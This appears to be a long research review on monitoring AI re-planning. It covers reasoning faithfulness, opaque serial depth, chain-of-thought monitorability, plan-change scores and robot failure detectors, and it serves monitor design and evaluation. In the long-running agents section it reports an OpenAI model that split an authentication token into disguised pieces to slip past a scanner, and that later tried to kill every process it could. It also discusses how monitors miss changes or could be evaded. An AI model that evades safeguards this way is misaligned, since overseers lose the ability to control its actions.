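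The missing trace is weaker evidence than the case with the hint, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. With the hint, the researchers could follow the influence of the suggested answer back to the intermediate steps. The text looked like a search for an unknown answer, but the model was constructing steps that led to the suggested one. Constructing such an argument can involve planning, but a reader could learn nothing from any "wait" in it about how the model chose its answer.

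An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right and no hint is involved. When the model adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the approximate sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it describes adding the ones and carrying the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe arithmetic from text written by people but had to learn its own method for doing it. Similarly, a model might describe its planning as weighing several options only because people describe their decisions that way.

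These are selected examples from an older model, so they show that such mismatches occur and say little about how often.

Long or persistent reasoning isn't safe evidence of deliberation either. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, which they could repeat as often as they liked. The researchers note that the number of measurements, which could be read as a sign of effort, does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour, because language models can get stuck in a loop when a task requires the same output repeatedly. A better test would be whether the model measures more when the readings disagree and stops when they agree.

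### A grid-world agent before and after it reasons

If a model's reasoning only justified decisions it had already made, its next action should be about as readable before the reasoning as after it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* partly tests this. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a text map of a maze and reasoned before each one-square move.

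The researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from just before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from just after it. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. The agent therefore often leaned towards a move before it reasoned, but the reasoning evidently did more than record a decision already made. A stronger test would compare the two predictions within each run, to see whether the reasoning reversed a leaning or only made it clearer.

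For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder was more accurate before the reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. A separate probe, which reconstructed the map from the agent's activity, fell from 75% to 60% accuracy during the reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider environment and longer plans to the next action.

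The evidence for longer plans is weak, since the decoder failed in more than nine cases out of ten. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, because an agent that has just moved right along a corridor will probably move right again. The plan also may not have faded, because the agent can reread a route once it has written it down, so it has less need to keep the whole route in its activity at the few tokens the researchers examined.

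The agent's mistakes partly fitted its inaccurate picture of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one, which supports the earlier warning against treating every wrong action as a habit. But in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some of these matches are probably luck. The researchers also tried to alter the agent's beliefs by transplanting activity from runs with the agent or goal somewhere else. This changed its actions only when they edited all layers at once, at the tokens of the map or just before the action. They do not claim to have shown that the decoded map guides the moves.

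Mirroring, rotating or transposing the maze, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change the agent's behaviour, but adding a useless object did. When a maze contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Non-optimal moves were rare, but three quarters of them went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

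The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, heading for the key resembles a habit, and the written reasoning might help to identify it. An agent that writes "I need the key for the door" has a false belief about the maze, while one that heads for the key without mentioning it may be following the association.

### How much can happen between two tokens

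The rhyme experiments show that some planning goes unwritten. To limit how much could, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something readable, such as a token. They break the network down into simple operations, for example adding two numbers or taking the larger of two, and count how many have to happen one after another:

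depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path through C)

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, and f is the function the network computes. The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size, because a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make hard computations seem shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added in parallel and their sums then added together. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, so the network's depth is at most 9.

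In a standard language model, every token counts as readable, so the longest opaque chain is one forward pass with the context at its maximum length. The researchers' hand-calculated bounds on this chain for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Most of these steps are parts of long sums, so the models could take far fewer planning steps than that. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds only 20 steps.

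Other designs behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of a layer and C is the number of unreadable reasoning steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard language model, written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that carries hidden numbers from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Model that feeds its last layer's numbers back in, instead of tokens | L × C × (log T + log D) |
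| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The researchers also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. But much of this gap comes from the number of layers. The mixture has 28 layers, and the smallest Gemma 3, which has 26, has a bound of 5,728. The mixture's bound per layer is about a third lower, and other differences in design may explain some of that.

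### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which parts of a computation are readable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Sheffield and colleagues propose a fixed rule, under which a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Developers must not have since added other kinds of output or changed the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous internal numbers. Developers can calculate the resulting measure, which Sheffield and colleagues call NLS depth, from the design and training plan before they train the model.

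They also count steps differently. Any operation on two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, however complicated it is, so several of the earlier steps can merge into one. This reduces the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable with each other. For a standard model, the new measure is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

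where d is the width of the network, S is the length of the context, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by only about 22% a year. A design change could raise it much faster. A model that took 1,000 reasoning steps by feeding its internal numbers back into itself would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. It could revise a plan many times without writing about it.

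DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores high on this measure partly because it repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which could hardly hold a dangerous plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. More importantly, the measure counts text as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish. They chose this deliberately so that the depth can be known in advance, and they recommend measuring separately how much the text reveals. A low depth limits how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down, but it doesn't ensure that what the model writes is true.

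### Measuring what a reader can tell

Written reasoning is monitorable for a property if a reader can use it to tell whether the property holds. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) based much of their case for monitoring on the idea that hard tasks force a model to think out loud. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *A pragmatic way to measure chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers a check of whether the text is coherent and covers the expected reasoning. They regard this as a sanity check, because a coherent text could still misrepresent the model's computation.

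*Monitoring monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) developed three kinds of test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise. All of them ask a reader, usually another language model, to infer something the experimenter already knows:

- **Intervention.** Did the experimenter change the prompt, for example by adding a hint?
- **Process.** Which steps did the model use to reach a correct answer?
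- **Outcome.** Does the final response have a certain property?

In an intervention test of re-planning, an experimenter could tell the model midway through half of the runs that a train has been cancelled. A reader who saw only the reasoning would then guess which runs included the cancellation. The test would be fair only where the cancellation changed the booking, because a model has little reason to mention a train it never meant to take. A process test comes closer to showing whether the model revised its plan, but it needs an independent record of how the model reached its decision. For a real model, getting that record usually means intervening on the text or the internal activity.

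Models have struggled to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without written reasoning, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training could eventually teach them how.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports substantially lower monitorability than for the company's previous models, according to Sheffield and colleagues, who consider the cause unclear. Some reports suggest that Astra runs the same layers several times for each token, which would make it deeper. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

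An increase of that size would be small compared with the thousandfold jump that unreadable reasoning steps could bring. If the increase caused the decline, monitorability is more sensitive to depth than the gradual growth of ordinary models would suggest. Otherwise, something the depth measure ignores, such as a change in training, made Astra's reasoning less informative. Either way, the absence of "wait" from Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence that Astra kept to its plan than it would have been for an earlier model.

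## How would a monitor for re-planning be built and checked?

Nobody can read every plan that a robot or a coding agent makes, so a program has to watch for changes and alert a person when one matters. The builder has to decide which event the monitor should detect, which signal it reads, how it measures a change, how large a change sets off the alarm, and what the alarm does. Researchers have tested monitors for robot failures and for rule-breaking by language agents, which don't target re-planning, but several measure something close to it.

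### Naming the event

For the delivery robot, the event could be that the new plan replaces at least one of the old plan's remaining movements between rooms.

Robotics researchers use the word "re-planning" differently. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and many such policies predict a chunk of actions at once. In the experiments in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), the policy π0 predicts 50 actions, executes the first five, and then "re-plans" by predicting another 50. An alarm for re-planning in this sense would sound after every five actions. By the definition used here, π0 has re-planned only if the new chunk replaces actions still pending in the old one.

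### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What the monitor records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logged switch | When a selector called the planner | Whether the new plan differs from the old one |
| Decoded plan | Future actions that a probe reads from internal activity | Parts of the plan that no probe looks for |
| Written reasoning | Plans and corrections in the text | Changes that the model doesn't write down |
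| Sequence of actions | What the system does, or the next actions it outputs | Changes that haven't reached the output yet |

A log works well as a cue to compare the old plan with the new one. The comparison is easier for policies that predict chunks of actions, because their output already includes the pending actions and no probe has to be trained. OpenVLA, another robot policy, outputs one action at a time, so it has no pending actions to compare. Ma and colleagues instead use the distance between consecutive actions, but this measures how jerkily the robot moves and would barely register a smooth turn towards a different destination.

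A monitor is more useful if it records both the plan a probe decodes from the network and the robot's actions. If the decoded plan changes but the robot keeps following the old one, either the probe has misread the network or the plan it reads doesn't control the robot.

### The plan-change score

A simple measure of re-planning is the share of pending actions that the new plan no longer contains in the same order:

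C = (pending actions replaced or dropped) / (pending actions)

Suppose the robot has a plan of 12 actions and has completed two, so ten are pending. Its next plan keeps six of these, replaces four, and adds three new actions at the end. The score is 4/10, or 0.4. The monitor removes the two completed actions from the old plan before comparing, so that their absence from the new plan doesn't count as a change. The three additions don't count either, because they replace nothing.

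The monitor can match the actions by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, with or without gaps. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, borrow this method from "diff", a program that compares two versions of a file. If the robot only waits for somebody to pass, the new plan contains the wait as one extra action, but all ten pending actions still match, so the score is zero.

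The score also counts actions that the new plan drops without a substitute. This is useful because a user would want to know if a coding agent dropped "ask for approval" from its plan. But the score ignores insertions. If the agent planned to run the tests and then write a report, and it now plans to switch off the logging in between, the score is zero because both pending actions are still in the plan. The monitor should therefore list insertions separately.

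The monitor should show the changed actions as well as the share of pending actions that changed, because replacing "copy the backup" with "delete the backup" in a list of ten gives a share of only 0.1. The share is also very coarse when few actions are pending. If two are left, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Plan stability in classical planning

Researchers in classical planning, where a program searches through actions with known conditions and effects, have compared old and new plans for two decades. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repairing a plan that no longer fits with planning again from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also be quicker. The paper called the similarity between the old and new plans "stability", by analogy with the term in control theory, as *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains.

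Their measure adds the actions missing from the new plan to the extra actions in it. In the example, six actions are missing (two completed and four replaced) and seven are extra (four replacements and three additions), so the distance is 13. A robot that had only completed two actions and added three would have a distance of 5 without any re-planning. Completed actions hardly matter when researchers compare two planners that start from the same situation, because they add the same amount to both distances. A monitor compares plans from different moments, so it has to remove the completed actions.

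Patrón and Birch object that the measure ignores order. It treats "A, then B" and "B, then A" as identical, although it makes a difference whether a robot switches off an alarm before or after it opens the door. Their alternative is

D = (missing + extra) / (length of old plan + length of new plan)

with both counts taken from the longest common subsequence. For the two orders of A and B, one action is missing and one is extra, so D is 2/4, or 0.5. For the ten pending actions in the robot example, D is 8/20 without the additions, the same as the plan-change score. With the additions it rises to 11/23, or about 0.48, so it partly measures how far the robot has extended its plan.

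Whether a system repairs its plan or starts from scratch also affects where to set the alarm threshold. A system that starts from scratch may return a completely different route that is no better than a small repair. The same broken lift could then produce a score of 0.2 in a system that repairs its plan and 0.9 in one that starts from scratch, so a threshold that suits the first may be useless for the second.

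### When plans vary by chance

Many robot policies choose their actions partly at random. If a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, two predictions from the same camera image may go different ways, and a monitor that compares them will report a change although nothing has happened. A designer can measure this random variation by saving the system's state, generating many plans from it, and scoring the plans against each other. If they typically differ by 0.3, a score of 0.4 is only weak evidence that the policy has re-planned.

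Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, deal with this by comparing whole distributions. Their method, STAC, draws a batch of action sequences at each prediction. It then measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the moments that both cover, and adds up these distances during the run:

η = Σ D(old predictions, new predictions)

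The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the final totals from a set of successful runs. If new runs resemble those runs, at most about 5% of the successful ones should trigger a false alarm.

That guarantee requires enough runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task but only ten for a real robot. A new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten earlier ones, so ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%, even with the threshold set at the highest score.

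A running total works well for detecting the erratic behaviour that STAC is meant to catch, such as jittering between left and right. It works less well for re-planning, because one decisive switch can add as much to the total as a long stretch of slight wobbling. A re-planning monitor should therefore apply a threshold to each comparison and use the total as a separate warning of jitter.

The total may also give late alarms, because it has to reach a level that successful runs normally approach only at the end. When Xu and colleagues reproduced STAC, it nearly always detected failures after the average successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step to draw 256 predictions, about 40 times as long as their own density score took. They calculated a time-varying threshold from successful runs, so a score that is normal while the robot grips an object can still set off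 the alarm while the robot moves through empty space.

Ma and colleagues use a cheaper comparison that needs only one prediction per step:

c = (1/M) × Σ ‖old pending action j − new action j‖

This is the average distance between the first M actions of the new chunk and the old chunk's actions for the same moments. M is at most the number of actions the robot executes before the next prediction, so for π0 the method compares five of the 45 pending actions. It will detect a sudden jerk, but not a change that begins ten actions later. To detect re-planning early, a monitor would have to compare the rest of the chunk too.

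### How well robot monitors detect failures

On a simulated task with two robots closing a box, STAC detected 99% of the failures with unfamiliar box sizes and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes. It did much worse when the robots failed steadily, for example by stalling or drifting off course, because it can't detect a bad plan that the policy carries out confidently. In a test designed around such cases, it caught only 44% of the failures.

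Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, detected 93% of the failures in that test but raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. The video model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one that is about to knock something over.

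*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on a policy's internal activity to predict whether the run will fail. The network learns from failed and successful runs on several tasks, and the researchers kept some tasks out of training to test it. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The table averages their results over the three simulated settings where they could run all four methods.

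| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| Density score | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| Two-network novelty score | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| STAC with one prediction per step | 74.2% | 73.7% |

Comparing successive predictions performs worst on familiar tasks but does almost as well on unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging for a plan-change score, because a monitor can check whether two plans agree without knowing what the task normally looks like. The evidence is thin, though, because each setting had only one to three unfamiliar tasks at a time, and the results for individual settings varied a lot.

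SAFE is also fast, adding less than a millisecond to each prediction. But its training labels apply to whole runs, so they mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, even those before anything went wrong. Ma and colleagues show two runs in which SAFE's alarm came too early or too late. For each of three policies, they went through 500 runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. Their detector learns first from action patterns, such as disagreement between chunks, and then from the runs whose labels would help it most. They report that it locates failures better than earlier methods.

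Timing matters even more for a re-planning monitor than for a failure monitor. An alarm that comes twenty steps after the robot has changed its route is of little use to someone who wants to approve the new route.

### Calibrating with planted changes

Marking frames by hand is slow, and a person watching the video can't see a change of plan before it affects the robot's movements. An experimenter can instead cause a change of plan at a known moment by changing the environment. For example, a "closed" sign could appear on the lift door at step 40 while the robot is on its way there, or the timetable could change after the tenth action of a language agent booking a train. For comparison, the experimenter repeats each run from the same saved state without changing the environment.

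The planted event gives the robot an opportunity to re-plan but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the lift closes in 200 runs. In 180 of them the robot switches to the stairs, and in 20 it waits at the lift door. The monitor raises an alarm in 162 of the 180 runs, a detection rate of 90%, and in three of the 20. The robot kept its plan in those 20 runs, so they don't count as misses, and the three alarms are false. If the monitor also raises an alarm in ten of the 200 unchanged runs, the false-alarm rate in those runs is 5%.

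The experimenter should start timing when the robot could first have seen the sign, since a robot in another corridor has no reason to change its plan yet. Recording when the plan changed and when the alarm sounded then helps to separate the policy's delay in reacting to the sign from the monitor's delay in detecting the change.

The second time is the hardest to establish. If the monitor reads a decoded plan, the experimenter can't use the same probe to decide when the plan changed. One independent check is to stop the run at various moments, remove the sign, and see whether the robot still goes to the stairs. But a robot with a sensible planner may go back to the lift once the sign is gone, even if it had re-planned. It is probably better to force an immediate choice between lift and stairs at each moment, as with the language model that has to book a train before it writes "wait".

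Some planted changes should be irrelevant to the plan, like the control for perception in the devaluation test. For example, if the only change is a bright poster beside a working lift, and the robot takes the lift as planned, an alarm would be false.

Xu and colleagues introduced such a change by moving a simulated camera up 10 centimetres partway through a run. They also pulled at a towel while a real robot was folding it. In simulation, a threshold set using undisturbed runs still worked after the camera moved, but such a threshold did not work on the real robots in unfamiliar conditions.

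### Keeping some kinds of novelty for the test

A monitor calibrated on two hundred runs with a closed lift may have learned to detect the sign on the lift rather than re-planning. Testing it on new runs with the same sign would not reveal this, so the experimenter has to test it on kinds of change that were not used for calibration. For example, one could calibrate on blocked routes and changed delivery addresses, then test on missing objects, dim lighting and reworded instructions.

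Novel inputs can make the monitor unreliable in two ways. A probe's readings may become unstable, so that the plan seems to change at every step. Or the policy may keep producing confident but useless actions, and the monitor raises no alarm. In Agia and colleagues' box task, three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised false alarms on every successful run with unfamiliar boxes. Uncertainty scores can instead miss a failure when several networks agree on the same wrong action.

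In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the SAFE detector for new conditions. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded the instructions, ran the policy again, and used these runs to train the detector and set its threshold. Detection improved in two simulated and two real settings. On a real robot running π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54.

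That result, an F1 of 0.54, is below the simplest baseline. A detector that calls every run a failure scores 0.73 on the same test because more than half of the runs failed. Such a detector would be useless in practice, so the comparison mostly shows that F1 is a poor measure when failures are this common. Still, a monitor that scores 0.54 is hardly reliable. The improvement also came from anticipating the kinds of change the robot would meet, which is by definition impossible for a truly unexpected change.

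A separate novelty score can help with this if the monitor uses it to report how reliable its readings are. The monitor should distinguish "no change detected" from "input too unfamiliar to tell" in its output.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and re-plans in 100 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of the changes gives 90 correct alarms. If it also sounds in 5% of the other 9,900 decisions, it gives 495 false ones. Only 90 of 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. With b as the share of decisions in which the system re-plans, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

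share of alarms that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.9% | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct to only about 17%, so it is usually better to reduce false alarms first.

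The same calculation applies to the robot results. STAC detected 99% of failures with a 7% false alarm rate in a test where the policy failed in 59% of runs, so about 95% of its alarms were right. With the same rates in a warehouse where 1% of runs fail, about 12% of its alarms would be right.

A false-alarm rate can be measured per decision or per run. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.5% per decision gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 60 decisions, and a rate of 5% gives a chance of about 95%. A designer comparing two monitors should check that both rates use the same unit. The designer should also estimate how often re-planning happens in ordinary use, because planted changes make it artificially common.

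A second check can remove many false alarms. If another monitor with the same rates checks only the 585 alarms, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct ones and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so around 77% of the confirmed alarms are correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same internal activity.

### Watching long-running language agents

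An observer learns too little from single actions when a language agent works for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them when it ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

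This is re-planning in a plain sense, because the model replaced a failed step and kept the same goal. Only the blocked step changed, so the plan-change score might be quite small. The incident was serious because of the purpose of the new steps, and a monitor that checked them one at a time could have approved each one.

After such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had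 permission to kill, but the command timed out.

OpenAI gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay for this monitor, so outsiders can't repeat the base-rate calculation. Replaying old incidents resembles testing with planted changes, except that the model doesn't always misbehave again at the same point. The same incidents also guided the design of the safeguards, so replaying them can't show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of workaround. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is somewhat reassuring, but it might not have seen a circumvention that the monitor missed. It also says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a practical problem here too.

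### A new plan or a new goal

A high plan-change score is not evidence of a fault, because a system that is working properly sometimes has to change its plan. For example, a robot should take the stairs when the lift is broken rather than keep waiting. Fox and colleagues give two reasons for replacing a plan: the world differs from what the planner expected, or the goal has changed. A monitor has to distinguish between these, because only a change of goal that nobody asked for suggests that the system has stopped doing its job.

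Comparing where the old and new plans would end is a good start. Patrón and Birch include this in their measure of similarity:

proximity = 1 − α × (difference in plans) − (1 − α) × (difference in end states)

The difference in end states is the share of yes-or-no facts about the final situation that change, and α, normally 0.5, sets the balance between this and the difference in actions. A monitor should report the two differences separately, because combining them can make a plan with the wrong destination appear closer to the original than one with the right destination. Suppose the robot switches to the stairs and replaces four of ten actions, but still delivers to room 312. Its proximity to the old plan is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it instead changes one of the ten actions and delivers the parcel to room 205, and two of 20 facts about the end state change, the proximity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1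 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9.

End states can also differ without any change of goal. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a truck has to deliver two packages. Two equally short plans do this, but one leaves the truck at a different depot from where it started. The paper defines a plan's "disruption" as the number of facts it changes, which is six for that plan and four for the other. The monitor should therefore check first whether the new plan still achieves everything the user asked for. If it does, a higher disruption means that the plan has more side effects, which may be a reason to look at it but doesn't show that the goal has changed.

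When nobody can list an agent's goal as a set of facts, an experimenter can start fresh copies of the system, give them the original instruction and the new information, and see what they plan. If the fresh copies also choose the stairs when told that the lift is broken, the new information is enough to explain the change. If they nearly always keep the old plan, something else in the first system's history is responsible. The first system may have picked up a different goal, forgotten an instruction, or noticed a fact that the experimenter left out. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so forgetting could explain a changed plan even if the goal is the same.

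The test can miss a fault that the fresh copies share. If training taught every copy to pursue something other than the user's goal, they will all make the same unwanted change, and it will look justified. The test also doesn't check whether the change was permitted. Fresh copies of OpenAI's model might well have split the token in the same way, since getting round the scanner did serve the task.

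A reviewer therefore needs to ask about facts, goals and permission separately. For the delivery robot, the answers could look like this:

| What the robot does | New information | Still delivers to room 312? | Allowed? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the stairs | The lift is broken | Yes | Yes | Record it |
| Delivers to room 205 | The customer changed the address | No | Yes | Confirm the new address |
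| Delivers to room 205 | None | No | No | Pause and investigate |
| Forces a locked fire door | The lift is broken | Yes | No | Block the action |

### What the alarm should do

If only 15% of alarms are right, stopping the robot at every alarm would cause 495 needless stops for 90 useful ones. The system should first respond to an alarm without stopping the robot, such as by saving both plans and running a second check. If the check confirms that the plan changed, the system can refer the change to a person. It should stop the robot automatically only if the new plan contains an action that is forbidden or hard to undo.

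The monitor's delay limits what it can prevent. If the monitor needs 14 seconds and the robot reaches the fire door in five, the alarm comes too late unless opening the door requires approval. An alarm can also come too late to stop a language agent from deleting files. For such actions it is safer to require approval every time, whether or not the plan has changed.

Stopping can do damage too. A robot that halts on the stairs blocks them, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The experimenter should therefore include the response to an alarm in the planted tests, and measure how the run ends as well as whether the alarm sounded.

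## Where do comparisons with human and animal time scales fail?

Whether a delay is long depends on the surroundings. A monitor that is too slow for a moving robot may be fast enough for an agent that needs another hour to finish its report. Psychologists nevertheless use the number of seconds a decision takes as evidence of how a person or an animal made it, and AI researchers often apply the same idea to AI. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, for example, treats slow human reasoning as analogous to a machine's ability to improve its answer with more computation. Decision time is useful evidence in humans and animals for reasons that mostly don't hold for trained policies.

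### Why speed is informative in animals

Nerve signals take time to travel, and muscles take time to contract. An animal can do little to shorten either delay, so a very fast response leaves little time to compare alternatives.

An animal's surroundings also keep changing while it thinks. A rabbit that carefully weighs three escape routes may lose all of them. Because delay can do harm, a pause suggests that something about the choice made waiting worthwhile. *Pause before action* simulates this trade-off for people. The benefit of thinking grows quickly and then levels off, while the penalty for thinking keeps rising, so the net benefit peaks and then declines. When the simulation sets the penalty to zero, the net benefit never declines, so there is no reason to stop thinking.

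Experimenters can also limit people's time and observe the effect. The hurried people in the three-stage task planned less deeply. When people judge logical arguments under a time limit, they rely more on whether the conclusion sounds plausible and less on whether it follows. These results are better evidence than a correlation between slowness and careful thought, because the experimenter controlled the time.

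### Newell's bands of human action

The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell stated the scheme most clearly in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where he sorted human activity by how long it takes.

| Band | Time scale | What takes about this long |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | Processes in parts of a cell, a neuron or a neural circuit |
| Cognitive | 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds | A deliberate act, a simple operation, a small unit of a task |
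| Rational | Minutes to hours | Whole tasks |
| Social | Days to months | Activity that involves other people |

Each level of processing in the brain is roughly ten times slower than the one below, because each operation combines several lower-level ones. A neuron takes about a millisecond and a neural circuit about ten, so a deliberate act takes about 100 milliseconds. Someone who responds much faster than that has not had time to deliberate.

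This argument depends on the speed of neurons. A modern processor performs an elementary operation in less than a nanosecond, so the same reasoning would give a very different time for its fastest "deliberate act", and a faster processor would change that time again.

Newell's layers can be defined by processing cycles instead of seconds. *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) describes Sigma, a program in Newell's tradition that controls virtual characters. In each cycle, Sigma takes in information, draws inferences, selects an action, learns and produces output. A single cycle counts as reactive processing, and a sequence of cycles counts as deliberative. This definition works on any hardware, but it assumes that a single cycle can't compare possible futures. Leela's chess network can apparently look ahead within one forward pass, so counting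 passes would wrongly classify it as reactive.

### Three clocks

For an artificial system, it helps to keep three clocks apart:

- **Seconds** measure how long a person would wait for the action.
- **Serial steps** count the computations that had to wait for one another.
- **Environment steps** count how often the surroundings changed before the action arrived.

Suppose a language model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts. On one server it produces 50 tokens per second, and on another 1,000.

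| Clock | Slow server | Fast server |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 40 | 2 |
| Serial steps, counted in forward passes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Environment steps, if the surroundings change once a second | 40 | 2 |
| Environment steps, if the surroundings wait | 0 | 0 |

The model writes the same text and makes the same decision on both servers, but an observer who judged only by elapsed time might call the decision careful on the slower server and quick on the faster one.

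In an animal, the three clocks run at fairly stable rates relative to one another, because its neurons don't become twenty times faster and the world around it never pauses. Seconds can therefore serve as a measure of the other two. In an artificial system, people set the rates when they buy hardware, design the network or program the environment.

The relevant unit of time depends on the question. The number of serial steps limits how long a chain of reasoning the system can complete. The number of environment steps shows how outdated its observations may be when it acts. Seconds matter to a person who wants to intervene. If an experimenter reports only one of these, readers have to guess the others.

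### Latency depends on hardware, load and settings

For one model on one machine, response time is a fair substitute for token count. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) finds that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, and that some models took more than ten times as long with thinking switched on. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own servers, with an almost perfect linear fit. At that rate, the 2,000 tokens in the example would take about 95 seconds.

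Comparisons between models are much less reliable. On multiple-choice questions about surgery, *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports a median response time of 0.1 seconds for Gemini-Flash, 2.1 for o3 and 3.1 for Gemini-Pro. These times depend on the length of the reasoning, but also on the size of the model, the hardware and how many other customers were using the service. Differences between one model's own answers are easier to interpret. The median for o3 was 2.0 seconds for correct answers and 2.5 for wrong ones, possibly because it wrote less on questions that were easy for it, though confirming this would require the token counts.

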